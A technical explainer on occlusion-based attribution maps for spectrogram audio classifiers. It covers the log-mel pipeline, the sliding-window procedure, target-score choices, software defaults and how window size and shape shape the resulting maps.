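# Occlusion-based attribution for spectrogram classifiers

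## What does a spectrogram classifier take in, and what does an attribution map show?

Occlusion-based attribution explains a single prediction of a classifier by hiding part of the input, running the classifier again and recording how much its output changes. The result is an attribution map, an array that scores each part of the input by its importance to that prediction. The method comes from image recognition, but it also works on sound because many audio classifiers take a spectrogram as input. A spectrogram is a two-dimensional array showing how much energy a sound has at each frequency and time, so software written for images will run on it with few changes.

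People want these maps in factories, among other places. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, study systems that monitor machines by their sound. A false alarm can trigger an unnecessary inspection, and a missed fault can get worse, so technicians want to know whether an alarm is based on the machine's own sound or on noise and recording artefacts. A map can help answer that question only within the limits of the array, which holds much less information than the original sound.

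### From waveform to array

Digital audio starts as a waveform, a long list of pressure readings. One widely used format turns 0.96 seconds of audio into an array of 96 time frames by 64 frequency bands. Each of the array's 6,144 cells, called bins, holds the energy of one band in one frame. Hershey, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2016) used this format in *CNN Architectures for Large-Scale Audio Classification* to train image-recognition networks on the soundtracks of 70 million YouTube videos. Ellis (2019) announced a much smaller public classifier in *YAMNet*, which takes the same array and scores 521 kinds of sound event. TensorFlow's *YAMNet* documentation gives every step with its settings.

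The software first converts the audio to a single channel, which removes any difference between left and right, and resamples it to 16,000 samples a second. Resampling removes frequencies above 8,000 Hz, because capturing a frequency takes at least two samples per cycle.

Next comes the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). It takes a stretch of 25 ms, which is 400 readings, fades the edges with a weighting curve called the analysis window, and measures how strongly each frequency is present. Then it moves on by 10 ms, or 160 readings, and does the same again:

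X[m, k] = Σₙ x[n] · w[n − mH] · e^(−j2πkn/N)

Here x[n] is the waveform, w is the analysis window, H is the step of 160 samples, N is the transform length, m is the frame index and k is the frequency index. Ninety-six frames span 95 steps of 10 ms plus the 25 ms length of the last frame, so TensorFlow requires 0.975 seconds of audio, or 15,600 samples, rather than 0.96 seconds.

The STFT with these settings is reversible, so it loses no information, but it does fix the resolution. Long analysis windows separate frequencies well but blur time, and short ones do the opposite, a trade-off that *Deep Learning for Audio Signal Processing* (Purwins, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes for spectrograms in general. With a 25 ms window, frequencies must be at least about 40 Hz apart to be distinguished, and a one-millisecond click spreads over the two or three frames whose windows contain it.

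Each X[m, k] is a complex number with a magnitude, |X[m, k]|, and a phase, which is the oscillation's position in its cycle. The pipeline keeps the magnitude and drops the phase. *Poolformer* (2025) gives the usual reason, that phase plots tend to look noisy and unstructured, although the signal cannot be rebuilt without phase. Dropping phase also hurts classification on some tasks. Hidaka, Wakamiya and Kaburagi (2021), in *An Investigation of the Effectiveness of Phase for Audio Classification*, added phase information to a network's input on eight tasks and found significant gains on five. Accuracy at identifying a spoken language rose from 74.7% to 83.9% with the most helpful form of phase feature. With another form it fell to 49.2%, and on some tasks the network overfitted to the recording conditions. An attribution map over a magnitude spectrogram cannot show whether phase matters, because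 the classifier never receives it.

The fourth step groups frequencies into mel bands, which follow human pitch perception: equal steps on the mel scale sound like equal steps in pitch. A common formula turns a frequency of f hertz into

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

mels. YAMNet has 64 bands between 125 and 7,500 Hz. If they are overlapping triangles at even spacing on this scale, the lowest covers about 60 Hz and the highest about 560 Hz. Everything outside the range vanishes, and so does the exact position of a tone within its band, which matters most at the top. There is a benefit in return. When a sound plays slightly faster, its high components shift by more hertz than its low ones, and *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (2013) shows that in a plain spectrogram the high components of the two versions no longer overlap, whereas after mel averaging they do. The same blurring can hide things that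 a listener would notice. *Fréchet Audio Distance* (2018), which uses an earlier Google classifier with the same 96 by 64 input to judge music quality, warns that certain distortions could go undetected because the input ignores phase and uses mel bins.

Taking the logarithm of each value then turns the array into a log-mel spectrogram. YAMNet computes log(value + 0.001), adding the small offset to avoid the logarithm of zero. A silent bin therefore holds about −6.9 rather than 0, and doubling a loud value adds about 0.7. The logarithm alone would lose no information, but the offset maps all values far below 0.001 to nearly the same number.

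Many classifiers also normalise the spectrogram. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST; Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021), for example, receives spectrograms shifted and scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over the whole dataset. This loses no information, because the constants are fixed and the scaling can be reversed. Rescaling each clip by its own average, however, would erase how loud the clip was.

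Newer models have kept most of this recipe. In *Representation-Regularized Convolutional Audio Transformer for Audio Understanding*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still use 25 ms analysis windows every 10 ms, but with 128 mel bands instead of YAMNet's 64. Changing these settings after training can make a classifier much worse. In *STFT Frontend Mismatch in Pretrained Audio Spectrogram Transformers*, Wilkins, Lin and colleagues (2026) halved both the analysis window and the step without changing AST's trained weights. AST's mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks the right labels (1 is best), fell from 0.456 to 0.224. An attribution map made with the wrong settings would therefore explain a classifier that performs much worse than it does with the right ones.

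### From array to class scores

A convolutional neural network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the array. Each kernel produces a high value wherever the local pattern matches its weights, and later layers detect patterns among those values. In YAMNet, the last convolutional layer outputs a grid of only 3 by 2 positions, with 1,024 values at each. Dividing the input evenly gives each position 32 frames by 32 bands, though its values depend on a wider area. The network then averages over the six positions, leaving 1,024 numbers for the whole clip, and a final layer turns these into 521 scores, which do not show where in the clip the evidence was.

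A transformer first cuts the array into patches. AST uses patches of 16 by 16 bins that overlap by 6, a rule that would cut the 96 by 64 array into 45 patches. A linear layer turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers and adds a learned code, the network's only record of the patch's position. The sequence also includes one extra list that belongs to no patch. In each of 12 layers, every list can take in information from all the others, and a final linear layer computes the class scores from the extra list. The audio branch in *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses the same design with 864 patches of 8 by 8 bins, six layers and four classes.

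Both kinds of network end in much the same way. If h is the final list of numbers for the clip, the score for class c is

z_c = w_c · h + b_c

where w_c and b_c are learned weights. This z_c is the logit, a class score before conversion to a probability. It can take any value, positive or negative. When several labels can be true at once, as with "Violin" and "Music", the network converts each logit separately with the sigmoid function, p_c = 1/(1 + e^(−z_c)). When exactly one label must be right, it uses the softmax, p_c = e^(z_c) / Σⱼ e^(z_j), which makes the probabilities sum to 1.

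An explanation needs one of these outputs as its target score, and the choice affects the map. Suppose hiding some bins lowers a logit by 3. Under the sigmoid, a fall from 8 to 5 lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.993, which would hardly show on a map, but a fall from 2 to −1 lowers it from 0.88 to 0.27. Under the softmax, the probability of one class can also drop just because the logit of another has risen.

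### What an attribution map shows

For one input and one target score, an attribution map assigns a number to each bin or group of bins. Normally, a positive number means the bin or group supported the class, and a negative number means it counted against the class. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, describe attribution as distributing a prediction score over the input's basic features. They add that in images and sound, a single pixel or moment is never influential by itself, because the information is in larger patterns such as edges, textures and frequencies.

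An attribution map depends on the target score as well as the clip. Xu and colleagues used a gradient-based method to compute maps for two labels, "Violin" and "Music", that a network had given the same violin recording in the 96 by 64 format. The maps were nearly opposite, although the researchers had expected them to match, reasoning that the network predicts music because it predicts violin. For "Violin", the attributions had a positive total in the upper half of the frequency range and a small negative total in the lower half, in a ratio of about 19 to −1. For "Music", the lower half was positive and the upper half negative. Seven violin samples taken together showed the same pattern. This is a small demonstration with one method, but it is reason enough to avoid the phrase "the map of this clip".

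An attribution map shows at most what the classifier uses, which can differ from what is in the sound. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home system that recognises an alarm amid barking dogs and crying babies. A good explanation should pick out the alarm, but it need not recover all of it, because the classifier may rely on only a salient part. Bins filled with the alarm's sound can therefore have low scores. High scores can also fall on something other than the sound that the label names. Hershey and colleagues note that the background ambience is informative for the label "Beach", and if a classifier had learned to use the hiss of a particular microphone, an accurate map would give that hiss high scores.

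Such a map would be correct even though it looked wrong. Buck and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which is how well a map matches what the classifier's output depends on, from plausibility, which is how sensible the map looks to a person. People's judgements of plausibility are unreliable for spectrograms anyway. Parekh and colleagues argue that highlighted regions mean less to an ordinary user on a spectrogram than on a photograph, and prefer explanations that people can listen to. Buck and colleagues consider visual maps practical for industrial monitoring, where the readers are technical staff.

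### How a spectrogram differs from a photograph

Both axes of a photograph represent space, and a cat remains a cat wherever it appears in the frame. A spectrogram's axes represent time and frequency. Moving a sound along the time axis only makes it earlier or later, but moving it along the frequency axis changes its pitch. Wyse (2017) points out in *Audio Spectrogram Representations for Processing with Convolutional Neural Networks* that if the frequencies are evenly spaced, the sound's shape in the spectrogram changes too.

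The mel scale reduces this effect without removing it. A violin playing the A above middle C produces energy at 440 Hz and its multiples (880, 1,320, 1,760 Hz and so on), which are called harmonics. On YAMNet's 64 bands, counted from the bottom, the first four harmonics fall near bands 9, 18, 25 and 31. An octave higher, they fall near 18, 31, 40 and 46, so both their positions and the gaps between them change. A listener hears one note, but it occupies several separate stripes with other material between them. A compact square placed on the array will cover some of the stripes and miss the rest. Since harmonics rise and fall together, those left visible may give the classifier much the same information as the hidden ones. Neighbouring frames also share information, because successive 25 ms analysis windows overlap by 15 ms.

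Sounds are also transparent, in Wyse's word. Two sounds at the same moment and frequency both contribute to the same bin, whereas a pixel in a photograph nearly always belongs to one object because nearer objects block farther ones. The sounds' waveforms add exactly, but their magnitudes add only roughly, because the sounds can reinforce or cancel each other depending on their phases. Taking the logarithm then makes each sound's contribution depend on the other. If a quiet sound adds 0.1 to a silent bin, the log value rises from −6.9 to −2.3. If a louder sound has already brought the bin to 1, the same 0.1 raises the log value by about 0.1. An attribution score for such a bin therefore applies to the mixture, and no map over bins can divide it between the two sounds.

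Finally, typical values differ much more between frequency bands than between regions of a photograph, so the same number can be ordinary in one band and unusual in another. Purwins and colleagues mention standardising each band separately for this reason. Hershey and colleagues still got good results with barely altered image networks, so these differences between spectrograms and photographs don't prevent classification. They matter more when someone has to decide what a bright patch on a map refers to.

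### When only the outputs are within reach

A method is model-agnostic if it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, not its weights or gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Occlusion is the only model-agnostic method of the four that Buck and colleagues compare. Grad-CAM, one of the others, works only on convolutional networks.

Occlusion needs only a classifier's outputs, which is decisive when a company offers the classifier only as an online service, or when it exists only in a form meant for running. Someone who trained the classifier and has its code can do without this property. *Quantized Yamnet* is a set of YAMNet versions with weights rounded to 8-bit integers, meant for conversion to C code on microcontrollers. The resulting programs return scores and normally offer no gradients. Occlusion also makes it easier to compare different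 systems, because the same procedure works on a convolutional network, a transformer or a system with no class scores, such as the detector of Buck and colleagues, which measures how far a recording lies from normal ones.

How a user can occlude a spectrogram depends on which input the classifier accepts. The microcontroller versions of YAMNet take the mel spectrogram directly, so a user can overwrite any of its bins. The standard YAMNet takes a waveform and computes the spectrogram internally, so a user with access only to its inputs and outputs has to alter the sound itself, for example by editing its STFT and converting the result back to audio. This conversion needs a phase for every bin, which usually comes from the original recording. Parekh and colleagues reuse that phase when they turn parts of a spectrogram back into sound.

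## How is an occlusion map computed?

Most occlusion software follows an experiment on photographs that Zeiler and Fergus described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to know whether an image classifier was finding the object in a picture or only using its surroundings. They covered part of the picture with a grey square, ran the classifier, moved the square and ran it again. For each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the label the classifier ranked first.

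One of their pictures shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. "Pomeranian" remained the top label for most positions of the square, but the top label became "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was visible. Recording the top label therefore shows which class replaces the original one, which the probability of "pomeranian" alone cannot show.

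Occlusion can track any number that the network produces, not just a class score. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded how strongly one group of values inside the network responded, choosing the group with the strongest response to the uncovered picture. In a photograph of a car, this group responded mainly to text on the bodywork, while the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. They conclude from three such pictures that the classifier locates objects, but three is a small sample, and they do not give the size of the square or how far it moved each time, both of which affect a map.

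Their map shows the probability that remains while the square covers each place, so important regions have low values. Most later maps show the drop from the original score, so important regions have high values. Subtracting either map from the original score gives the other, but a reader has to know which one is shown. MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, returned the drop in version 0.4.0. It has since switched to the remaining probability, so a colour scale that used to make important regions bright now makes them dark. The current documentation tells users to look for "more negative values", which is confusing because a probability is never below zero.

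### The sliding-window procedure

On a spectrogram, the grey square becomes a rectangle of bins. This rectangle is the window, which has nothing to do with the analysis window of the STFT. The stride is the distance the window moves between steps, and the fill is the set of values that overwrite the bins inside it. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Choose the target score, the window, the stride and the fill.
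2. Run the classifier on the original spectrogram and record the target score.
3. Place the window at its first position, usually a corner, overwrite the bins inside it with the fill, and run the classifier again.
4. Subtract the new score from the original one to get the drop for that position.
5. Restore the hidden bins, move the window by one stride and repeat, until the window has crossed the whole array.
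6. Give each bin the average of the drops from all the windows that covered it.

In symbols, let x be the spectrogram, f(x) its target score, W_k the set of bins under the window at position k, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ the spectrogram with those bins overwritten. The drop at position k is

d_k = f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)

and the attribution score of bin i is

A_i = (1/n_i) · Σ d_k, summed over every k for which W_k contains i,

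where n_i is the number of windows that covered the bin. Captum, an open-source library for the PyTorch framework, computes this average, and so does MindSpore, a framework from Huawei. With K window positions the procedure takes K + 1 forward passes, or runs of the classifier, so a small stride is expensive.

Because step 5 restores the occluded region, each drop measures the effect of removing only that region. The network must also compute the same fixed function for every score. Some networks contain components that act at random during training. Unless the user switches these off, two runs on the same spectrogram can give different scores, and the drops will include this random variation. MONAI switches the network to evaluation mode partly for this reason.

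A user can also hide sound before computing the array that the classifier reads. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, write the fill into the STFT and then compute the log-mel spectrogram with each classifier's own settings. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026) goes back further, to the waveform, to explain language models that accept audio. The method deletes one frequency band from the STFT of the whole recording, converts the rest back to sound and runs the model again. It measures the probability of one token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's answer rather than a class score, with the question and all earlier tokens held fixed. Steps 2 to 4 are otherwise the same.

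### A worked example

Suppose a clip has four time slices, and the classifier gives "dog bark" a probability of 0.90. The window covers two slices and moves one slice at a time, so it has three possible positions.

| Hidden slices | Remaining probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Only the first window covers slice 1, so its score is 0.05. Slice 2 gets the average of 0.05 and 0.50, which is 0.275. Slice 3 gets the average of 0.50 and 0.45, which is 0.475, and slice 4 gets 0.45 from the last window alone. The map peaks at slice 3, which looks right because both windows covering it caused large drops.

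The score of slice 4 is less trustworthy. A classifier that adds up evidence could produce exactly the drops in the table if slice 2 contributed 0.05, slice 3 contributed 0.45 and the other two contributed nothing. Slice 4 would then be irrelevant, yet the map would give it 0.45, almost as much as slice 3, because the only window that covers it also covers slice 3. The three measurements cannot determine the separate contributions of four slices. Hiding slice 4 by itself would help, because a probability that stayed at 0.90 would show that the slice contributes nothing on its own.

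Each occlusion score is the average effect of hiding a region that includes the slice, not the slice's share of the prediction. The four scores add up to 1.25, which is more than the original probability of 0.90, so slice 3's score does not mean that it contributed 47.5 of the 90 percentage points.

### Negative scores

If hiding a region raises the target score, the drop is negative. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, gives the example of a dog photograph in which covering the mouth and legs raises a network's score for "miniature poodle". It explains that such areas are often evidence for another class. On a spectrogram, the equivalent might be a burst of engine noise that lowers the score for "dog bark".

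Negative scores may have other causes. Tilkorn, Mittag and Möller (2021), in *Visualising and Explaining Deep Learning Models for Speech Quality Prediction*, applied occlusion to a network that reads the spectrogram of a phone-quality or better speech recording and predicts how listeners would rate it, from 1 to 5. Hiding noise sometimes raised the predicted rating, but hiding a strong disturbance, clearly visible on the spectrogram, did not always do so. Tilkorn and colleagues think the mask caused this, since a sudden gap in the sound can be worse than the disturbance it replaces. Masking was also likely to lower the rating of a very good recording, for example one above 4, and to raise the rating of a poor one. A negative score in their maps may therefore reflect the low quality of the whole recording as much as anything particular to the hidden region.

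Some researchers remove the sign of each drop. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* replaces every negative drop with zero, so a frequency band counts as relevant only if deleting it makes the token less likely. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect depression from electrical recordings of the brain, uses absolute values instead. A drop of −0.10 becomes 0 if negative values are replaced with zero, and 0.10 if absolute values are used. With absolute values, a stretch of signal that counts against depression looks the same as one that counts for it. Buck and colleagues also normalise each map so that its values are non-negative and sum to one, which makes maps from different methods easier to compare but discards the sign and size of the original drops.

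The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. If one window lowers the score by 0.20 and another raises it by 0.20, a bin covered by both gets 0 when the changes are averaged first and 0.20 when absolute values are taken first. Both are valid, but the first measures the net effect, while the second measures how sensitive the classifier is to changes around that bin.

### Which score to subtract

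A probability close to 1 barely moves even when the logit falls a long way. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99, for example, is a drop of only 0.009, but as a logit it is

ln(0.999/0.001) − ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 6.91 − 4.60 ≈ 2.3

and it means that the odds in favour of the class have shrunk from 999 to 1 to 99 to 1. A map of logit drops shows that loss of evidence.

Logits, by contrast, can exaggerate changes at the bottom of the scale. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.001 is also a logit drop of about 2.3, although the classifier had already nearly ruled out the class. Probability drops are better for finding what would change the answer a user sees, while logit drops are better for locating the evidence.

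With a sigmoid output, the choice between probabilities and logits does not affect the order of the drops, because a lower probability always means a lower logit, but it can change the order of the bins after averaging, since a few extreme windows count for more on the logit scale. With a softmax output, the order of the drops can also change, because each probability depends on the logits of the other classes too.

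A user who sees only sigmoid probabilities can recover the logits. García-Peguinho and colleagues convert each probability q with ln(q/(1 − q)), which exactly reverses the sigmoid. This fails if a service rounds its outputs, because a probability shown as 1.00 has no finite logit. For a softmax probability, the formula gives the log odds of the class against all the others combined, which is a usable target but not the class's own logit.

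The user also has to choose which class's score to measure. García-Peguinho and colleagues always use the class that the dataset gives as correct, even when the classifier scores another class higher. For studying a mistake, it helps to compute maps for both the correct class and the predicted one, because the first shows only what supported the right answer. In MathWorks' *Investigate Audio Classifications Using Deep Learning Interpretability Techniques*, a network that sorts log-mel spectrograms into ten kinds of environmental sound misclassifies part of a chainsaw recording as a helicopter. The "helicopter" map for this clip is strongest at low frequencies, as are the maps for real helicopter recordings. This suggests that the network confused the low-frequency part of the chainsaw's sound with the sound of a helicopter.

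### Edges, overlap and software settings

Windows often do not fit the array exactly. With 96 frames, a window 20 frames wide and a stride of 20, Captum places five windows. The last one hides only the remaining 16 frames, so its drop is likely to be smaller for that reason alone. MindSpore rounds the number of positions down to four, so it never hides the last 16 frames. If the classifier relied on a click in that final 0.16 seconds, the map could not show it. MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity* function lets the user choose whether to clip windows at the edges. With clipping on, the first window is centred on the corner of the array, and windows at the edges hide less. With clipping off, the function uses only full-size windows that fit inside the array.

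Even when the windows fit, fewer of them cover the bins near an edge. With a window of 20 frames and a stride of one, a frame in the middle gets the average of 20 drops, but the first frame gets only one. Coverage can also be uneven throughout the map. According to the documentation for XAITK's *SlidingWindow*, another open-source tool, this happens when the stride does not divide the window size. With its default window of 50 and stride of 20, some bins away from the edges are under two windows and others under three. A stride larger than the window leaves gaps, and Captum rejects such settings.

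Programs also differ in how they handle overlapping windows. The MathWorks function keeps one drop per window position and stretches this grid to the size of the input. In the worked example, stretching the drops 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45 over four slices by copying the nearest value would give 0.05, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45. Slice 2 would then score 0.50 instead of 0.275, from the same three runs of the classifier. By default, MONAI computes a weighted average in which a window counts most for the bins near its centre. Its fill matches this weighting, reducing values to zero at the centre of the window and leaving them almost unchanged at the edges.

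The target score can also depend on software settings. Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity* documentation defines the drop on the class score before softmax, but the code uses whatever the supplied model returns, so a user who wants logits has to supply a model that outputs them. MathWorks recommends the softmax output for classification. By default, MONAI applies a sigmoid if the input has one channel and a softmax otherwise. Most spectrograms have one channel, while colour photographs have three, so a spectrogram classifier trained with softmax gets sigmoid scores unless the user changes the setting. If the classifier already returns probabilities, the extra sigmoid compresses them into the range from 0.50 to 0.73, which shrinks every drop.

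| Software | Value on the map | Default window | Default stride | Default fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | drop in the model's output | none, the user must set it | 1 | 0 |
| MONAI | remaining probability | 16 along each axis | 12 | fades to 0 at the centre |
| MathWorks | drop in the chosen output | 20% of the input along each axis | 10% of the input | mean of the input |
| Xplique | drop in the model's output | 3 along each axis | 3 | 0 |

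These defaults were chosen mostly for images. On YAMNet's array of 96 frames by 64 bands, Xplique's default window hides 9 of the 6,144 bins, the MathWorks window hides about 250, and XAITK's hides 2,500, or 41% of the clip. A silent bin in that array holds about −6.9, so filling a window with 0 does not silence it. Buck and colleagues say they used sliding windows, but their description of the method omits the size and stride, so a reader cannot tell how much sound each step removed.

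## How do the size and shape of the window change the map?

A small window can locate evidence to within a few bins, but it may leave enough of the evidence visible that the target score doesn't drop. A large window removes whole cues, but it blurs them together on the map and spreads their scores over everything else it covers. The better size depends on how the classifier combines evidence, which the user doesn't know in advance.

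The blurring comes from the averaging step. Suppose a classifier relies on a single frame, so that every window covering this frame causes the same drop d and all other windows cause none. The windows are full-height slices w frames wide, with a stride of one. Away from the edges, a frame k steps from the important one lies under w windows, and w − k of these also cover the important frame. Its score is therefore

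A = d · (1 − k/w), for k < w

When the evidence occupies a single frame, a window w frames wide produces a triangular peak on the map that is about w frames wide at half its height. For example, a 20-frame window with frames 10 ms apart gives a peak about 200 ms wide at half height.

A smaller window sharpens the map's peak only if it still removes the cue. Because analysis frames overlap, even a click appears in two or three of them, so a window one frame wide may leave the click detectable.

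### Two cues and three classifiers

Suppose a sound contains two cues, a and b. Each cue has the value 1 when present and 0 when hidden. Three simple classifiers all output 1 for this sound, but they respond differently to occlusion.

| Output f | Drop, a hidden | Drop, b hidden | Drop, both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b), either cue is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ab, both cues are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
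| (a + b)/2, each cue adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose either of the two lowest harmonics of the violin's A, near bands 9 and 18 of YAMNet's array, is enough for the classifier. A window four bands tall can't hide both at once, so the output never drops and the map is blank, even though the output depends entirely on these two harmonics. A window ten bands tall can hide both and causes a drop of 1, but the map then also gives credit to the eight bands in between.

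If the classifier needs both harmonics to recognise the violin, covering either one with the small window lowers the output by 1, so the two scores sum to 2 although the output is only 1. The ten-band window also lowers the output by 1, as it did for the first classifier. A user with only the large window therefore could not tell the two classifiers apart, while the small window alone would miss the first classifier's evidence.

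Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They ask whether the scores of any n features add up to the drop from hiding all n together. Occluding one feature at a time meets this condition for n = 1 by construction, but it meets it for every n only if the model behaves linearly, like the third classifier in the table, because one number per feature can't record how features interact. In their tests on images and text, the summed scores matched the actual drops less closely as n grew.

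Redundant evidence can extend far beyond the harmonics of one note. In *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) silenced the exact periods where annotators had marked the labelled sounds in AudioSet, a large collection of ten-second YouTube clips. Four networks kept about half of their mean average precision (0.203, down from 0.411, for an Audio Spectrogram Transformer), apparently by using the surrounding sound. The annotations covered only 16,996 of about 20,000 test clips, and if the rest were tested unaltered, they would account for some of the remaining precision. Even so, a window that exactly fits an event may cause only a modest drop in the score.

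### Early evidence from photographs

Ancona and colleagues mapped one photograph using grey squares of several sizes. Only the larger squares gave a map that concentrated on the main subject. The researchers say the number of features removed together strongly influences the result because the network is nonlinear.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compared occluding squares 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a cat and a dog, with "tiger cat" as the target. They judged 35 pixels a good compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. If the photograph had the usual 224 pixels on each side, a 35-pixel square hid about 2.4% of it. The same share of YAMNet's array would be roughly 15 frames by 10 bands, enough to cover two neighbouring harmonics of the violin note but not the first four. The 35-pixel choice reflects how maps of a single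 photograph looked, so there is no reason to apply it to sound.

*Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) describes a similar trade-off for a method that hides random sets of grid cells. Grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side gave maps that converged quickly but were coarse. Grids with more than 12 cells per side gave noisy maps unless the method used over 10,000 masks, and a single mask was less likely to capture a whole feature. Replacing the squares with irregular polygons improved the maps modestly.

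### Time slices, frequency bands and rectangles

On a spectrogram, a full-height time slice hides all frequencies for a short period, so the map shows when the evidence occurs. The slice removes all the harmonics of a note together, but also every other sound at that moment. A full-width frequency band hides a range of frequencies for the whole clip, so the map shows which frequencies matter but not when. The band suits a steady sound such as a motor's hum. It also removes every repetition of a beep at one pitch, whereas a time slice leaves the other repetitions in place.

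A rectangle shows both when and at which frequencies the evidence occurs, but it is the shape most vulnerable to redundancy because the same sound may continue on all four sides of it. Using rectangles also takes more runs of the classifier. Without overlap, YAMNet's array has 12 positions for time slices 8 frames wide, 8 for frequency bands 8 rows tall, and 96 for squares of 8 by 8 bins.

*Full-Frequency Temporal Patching and Structured Masking for Enhanced Audio Classification* (2025) argues that full-height input patches for a transformer keep harmonics together, while square ones break up the spectrum. The argument concerns a model's input rather than how to explain its output, but a square occlusion window breaks up a sound in the same way.

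*What Did the MLLM Hear?* builds a two-dimensional map without using rectangles. The method scores each of ten frequency bands by hiding it over the full recording, and it scores each moment from the language model's internal values. It then multiplies each band's score by each moment's score. This assumes that the same frequencies matter at every moment, and it can produce false peaks when they don't. Suppose a low beep at one second and a high beep at three seconds both support the word "beep". The product is high at both pitches at both times, so two of the four peaks fall where there was no beep. Multiplying a map of time slices by a map of frequency bands would cause the same error with an ordinary classifier.

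The regions in these maps can also include a lot of other sound. On average, the region marked for one event covered 26% of the time-frequency plane. Deleting it lowered the log-probability of that event's words by 0.925, but also lowered the log-probability of the other events in the caption by 0.562. Some of this effect on other events is unavoidable when sounds overlap.

The arrangement of the hidden bins can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues silenced five seconds of each ten-second AudioSet clip, either as one block or as regularly spaced strips. The mean average precision of two of their networks was as follows.

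| Silenced part of the clip | Audio Spectrogram Transformer | Convolutional network (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.411 | 0.382 |
| Middle 5 s | 0.337 | 0.299 |
| Alternate strips of 1 s | 0.321 | 0.237 |
| Alternate strips of 0.5 s | 0.236 | 0.130 |
| Alternate strips of 0.25 s | 0.052 | 0.020 |
| Alternate strips of 0.125 s | 0.032 | 0.014 |

With the shortest strips, both networks had become almost useless. When the researchers cut out the silences and joined the remaining 0.125-second fragments into a five-second clip, the scores recovered to 0.293 and 0.266. The fragments still held most of the useful information, so the gaps had caused the damage. An occlusion window makes only one gap at a time, which is much milder, but the window's edges can still cause part of the drop in score. Drops from windows of different shapes are therefore hard to compare, even if the windows hide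 the same number of bins.

### Matching the window to the network

In *How Phonemes Contribute to Deep Speaker Models?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) based their window on a network's structure. They studied which phonemes (the distinct sounds of speech, such as the "s" and "i" in "six") help a network recognise who is speaking. Their method, time-aligned occlusion, blurs a full-height slice seven frames wide, records the drop in the correct speaker's logit and moves the slice on by one frame.

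The window spans seven frames because two of the four networks slide their kernels only along the time axis, and each value in their last convolutional layer depends on seven frames, its receptive field. A narrower window would leave part of every value's input unaltered, while a seven-frame window alters the whole input of at least one value. Matching the window to the receptive field is sensible for small networks, but it gives no usable size for a transformer, in which every position can draw on the whole clip.

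In the test recordings, 60 speakers each said the digits from zero to nine. The researchers averaged the frame scores within each phoneme, leaving out frames whose receptive field reached into a neighbouring phoneme, which reduced the blurring at the boundaries. Vowels came out as the most important phonemes, and fricatives (hissing sounds such as "f" and "s") were among the least important. This was surprising because listening experiments had found fricatives to be among the more useful sounds for identifying speakers.

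The two findings can both be right. The listening experiments generally tested phonemes in isolation, whereas occlusion removes a short stretch and leaves the rest of the utterance. If either a fricative or the vowels around it would be enough to identify the speaker, the fricative does well when tested alone, but hiding it doesn't change the result, just as setting a to 0 leaves min(1, a + b) at 1 when b is 1. The researchers offer a similar explanation, that phonemes compete when the network combines a whole utterance. A low occlusion score therefore means that the network could identify the speaker without the phoneme, which may still carry information about the speaker.

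The phoneme rankings from time-aligned occlusion hardly depended on the network. They correlated at 0.92 or more across all four networks, even though two of them slide their kernels along both axes and have a different receptive field from the others. However, the ranking holds for the average speaker, and the important phonemes differed noticeably between speakers. The paper reports only the seven-frame window, so it is unclear whether a 20-frame window would have changed the order.

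### Regions that follow the sound

The hidden region can follow the outline of a sound instead of being a fixed rectangle. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) uses such regions to explain networks that transcribe or translate speech. It divides the spectrogram into segments with SLIC, an image-processing algorithm that groups neighbouring bins with similar energy, then hides random combinations of segments and measures how much the output changes. To test a map, the researchers deleted bins in order of importance and tracked how quickly transcription errors rose. A faster rise gives a higher score, because it means the map ranked the important bins nearer the top.

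Hiding individual bins scored 71.4, hiding cells of a fixed grid 90.7, and hiding SLIC segments 92.5. Most of the gain came from hiding small groups of bins instead of single ones, and following the spectrogram's contours added a little more. Part of the first gain may come from sampling, since the same 20,000 masks give less precise estimates for many thousands of bins than for a smaller number of segments. Fucci and colleagues combined three segmentations of different fineness, and using just one lowered the score only to 92.2. But the three had 400, 500 and 600 segments per second, a range too narrow to show much about the effect of size.

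Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, made a much broader comparison for photographs, testing over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 images and three convolutional networks. They scored each map by removing pixels from the image in order of importance, once starting with the least important and once with the most important. The score is the average class probability in the first case minus that in the second, so a good map scores high.

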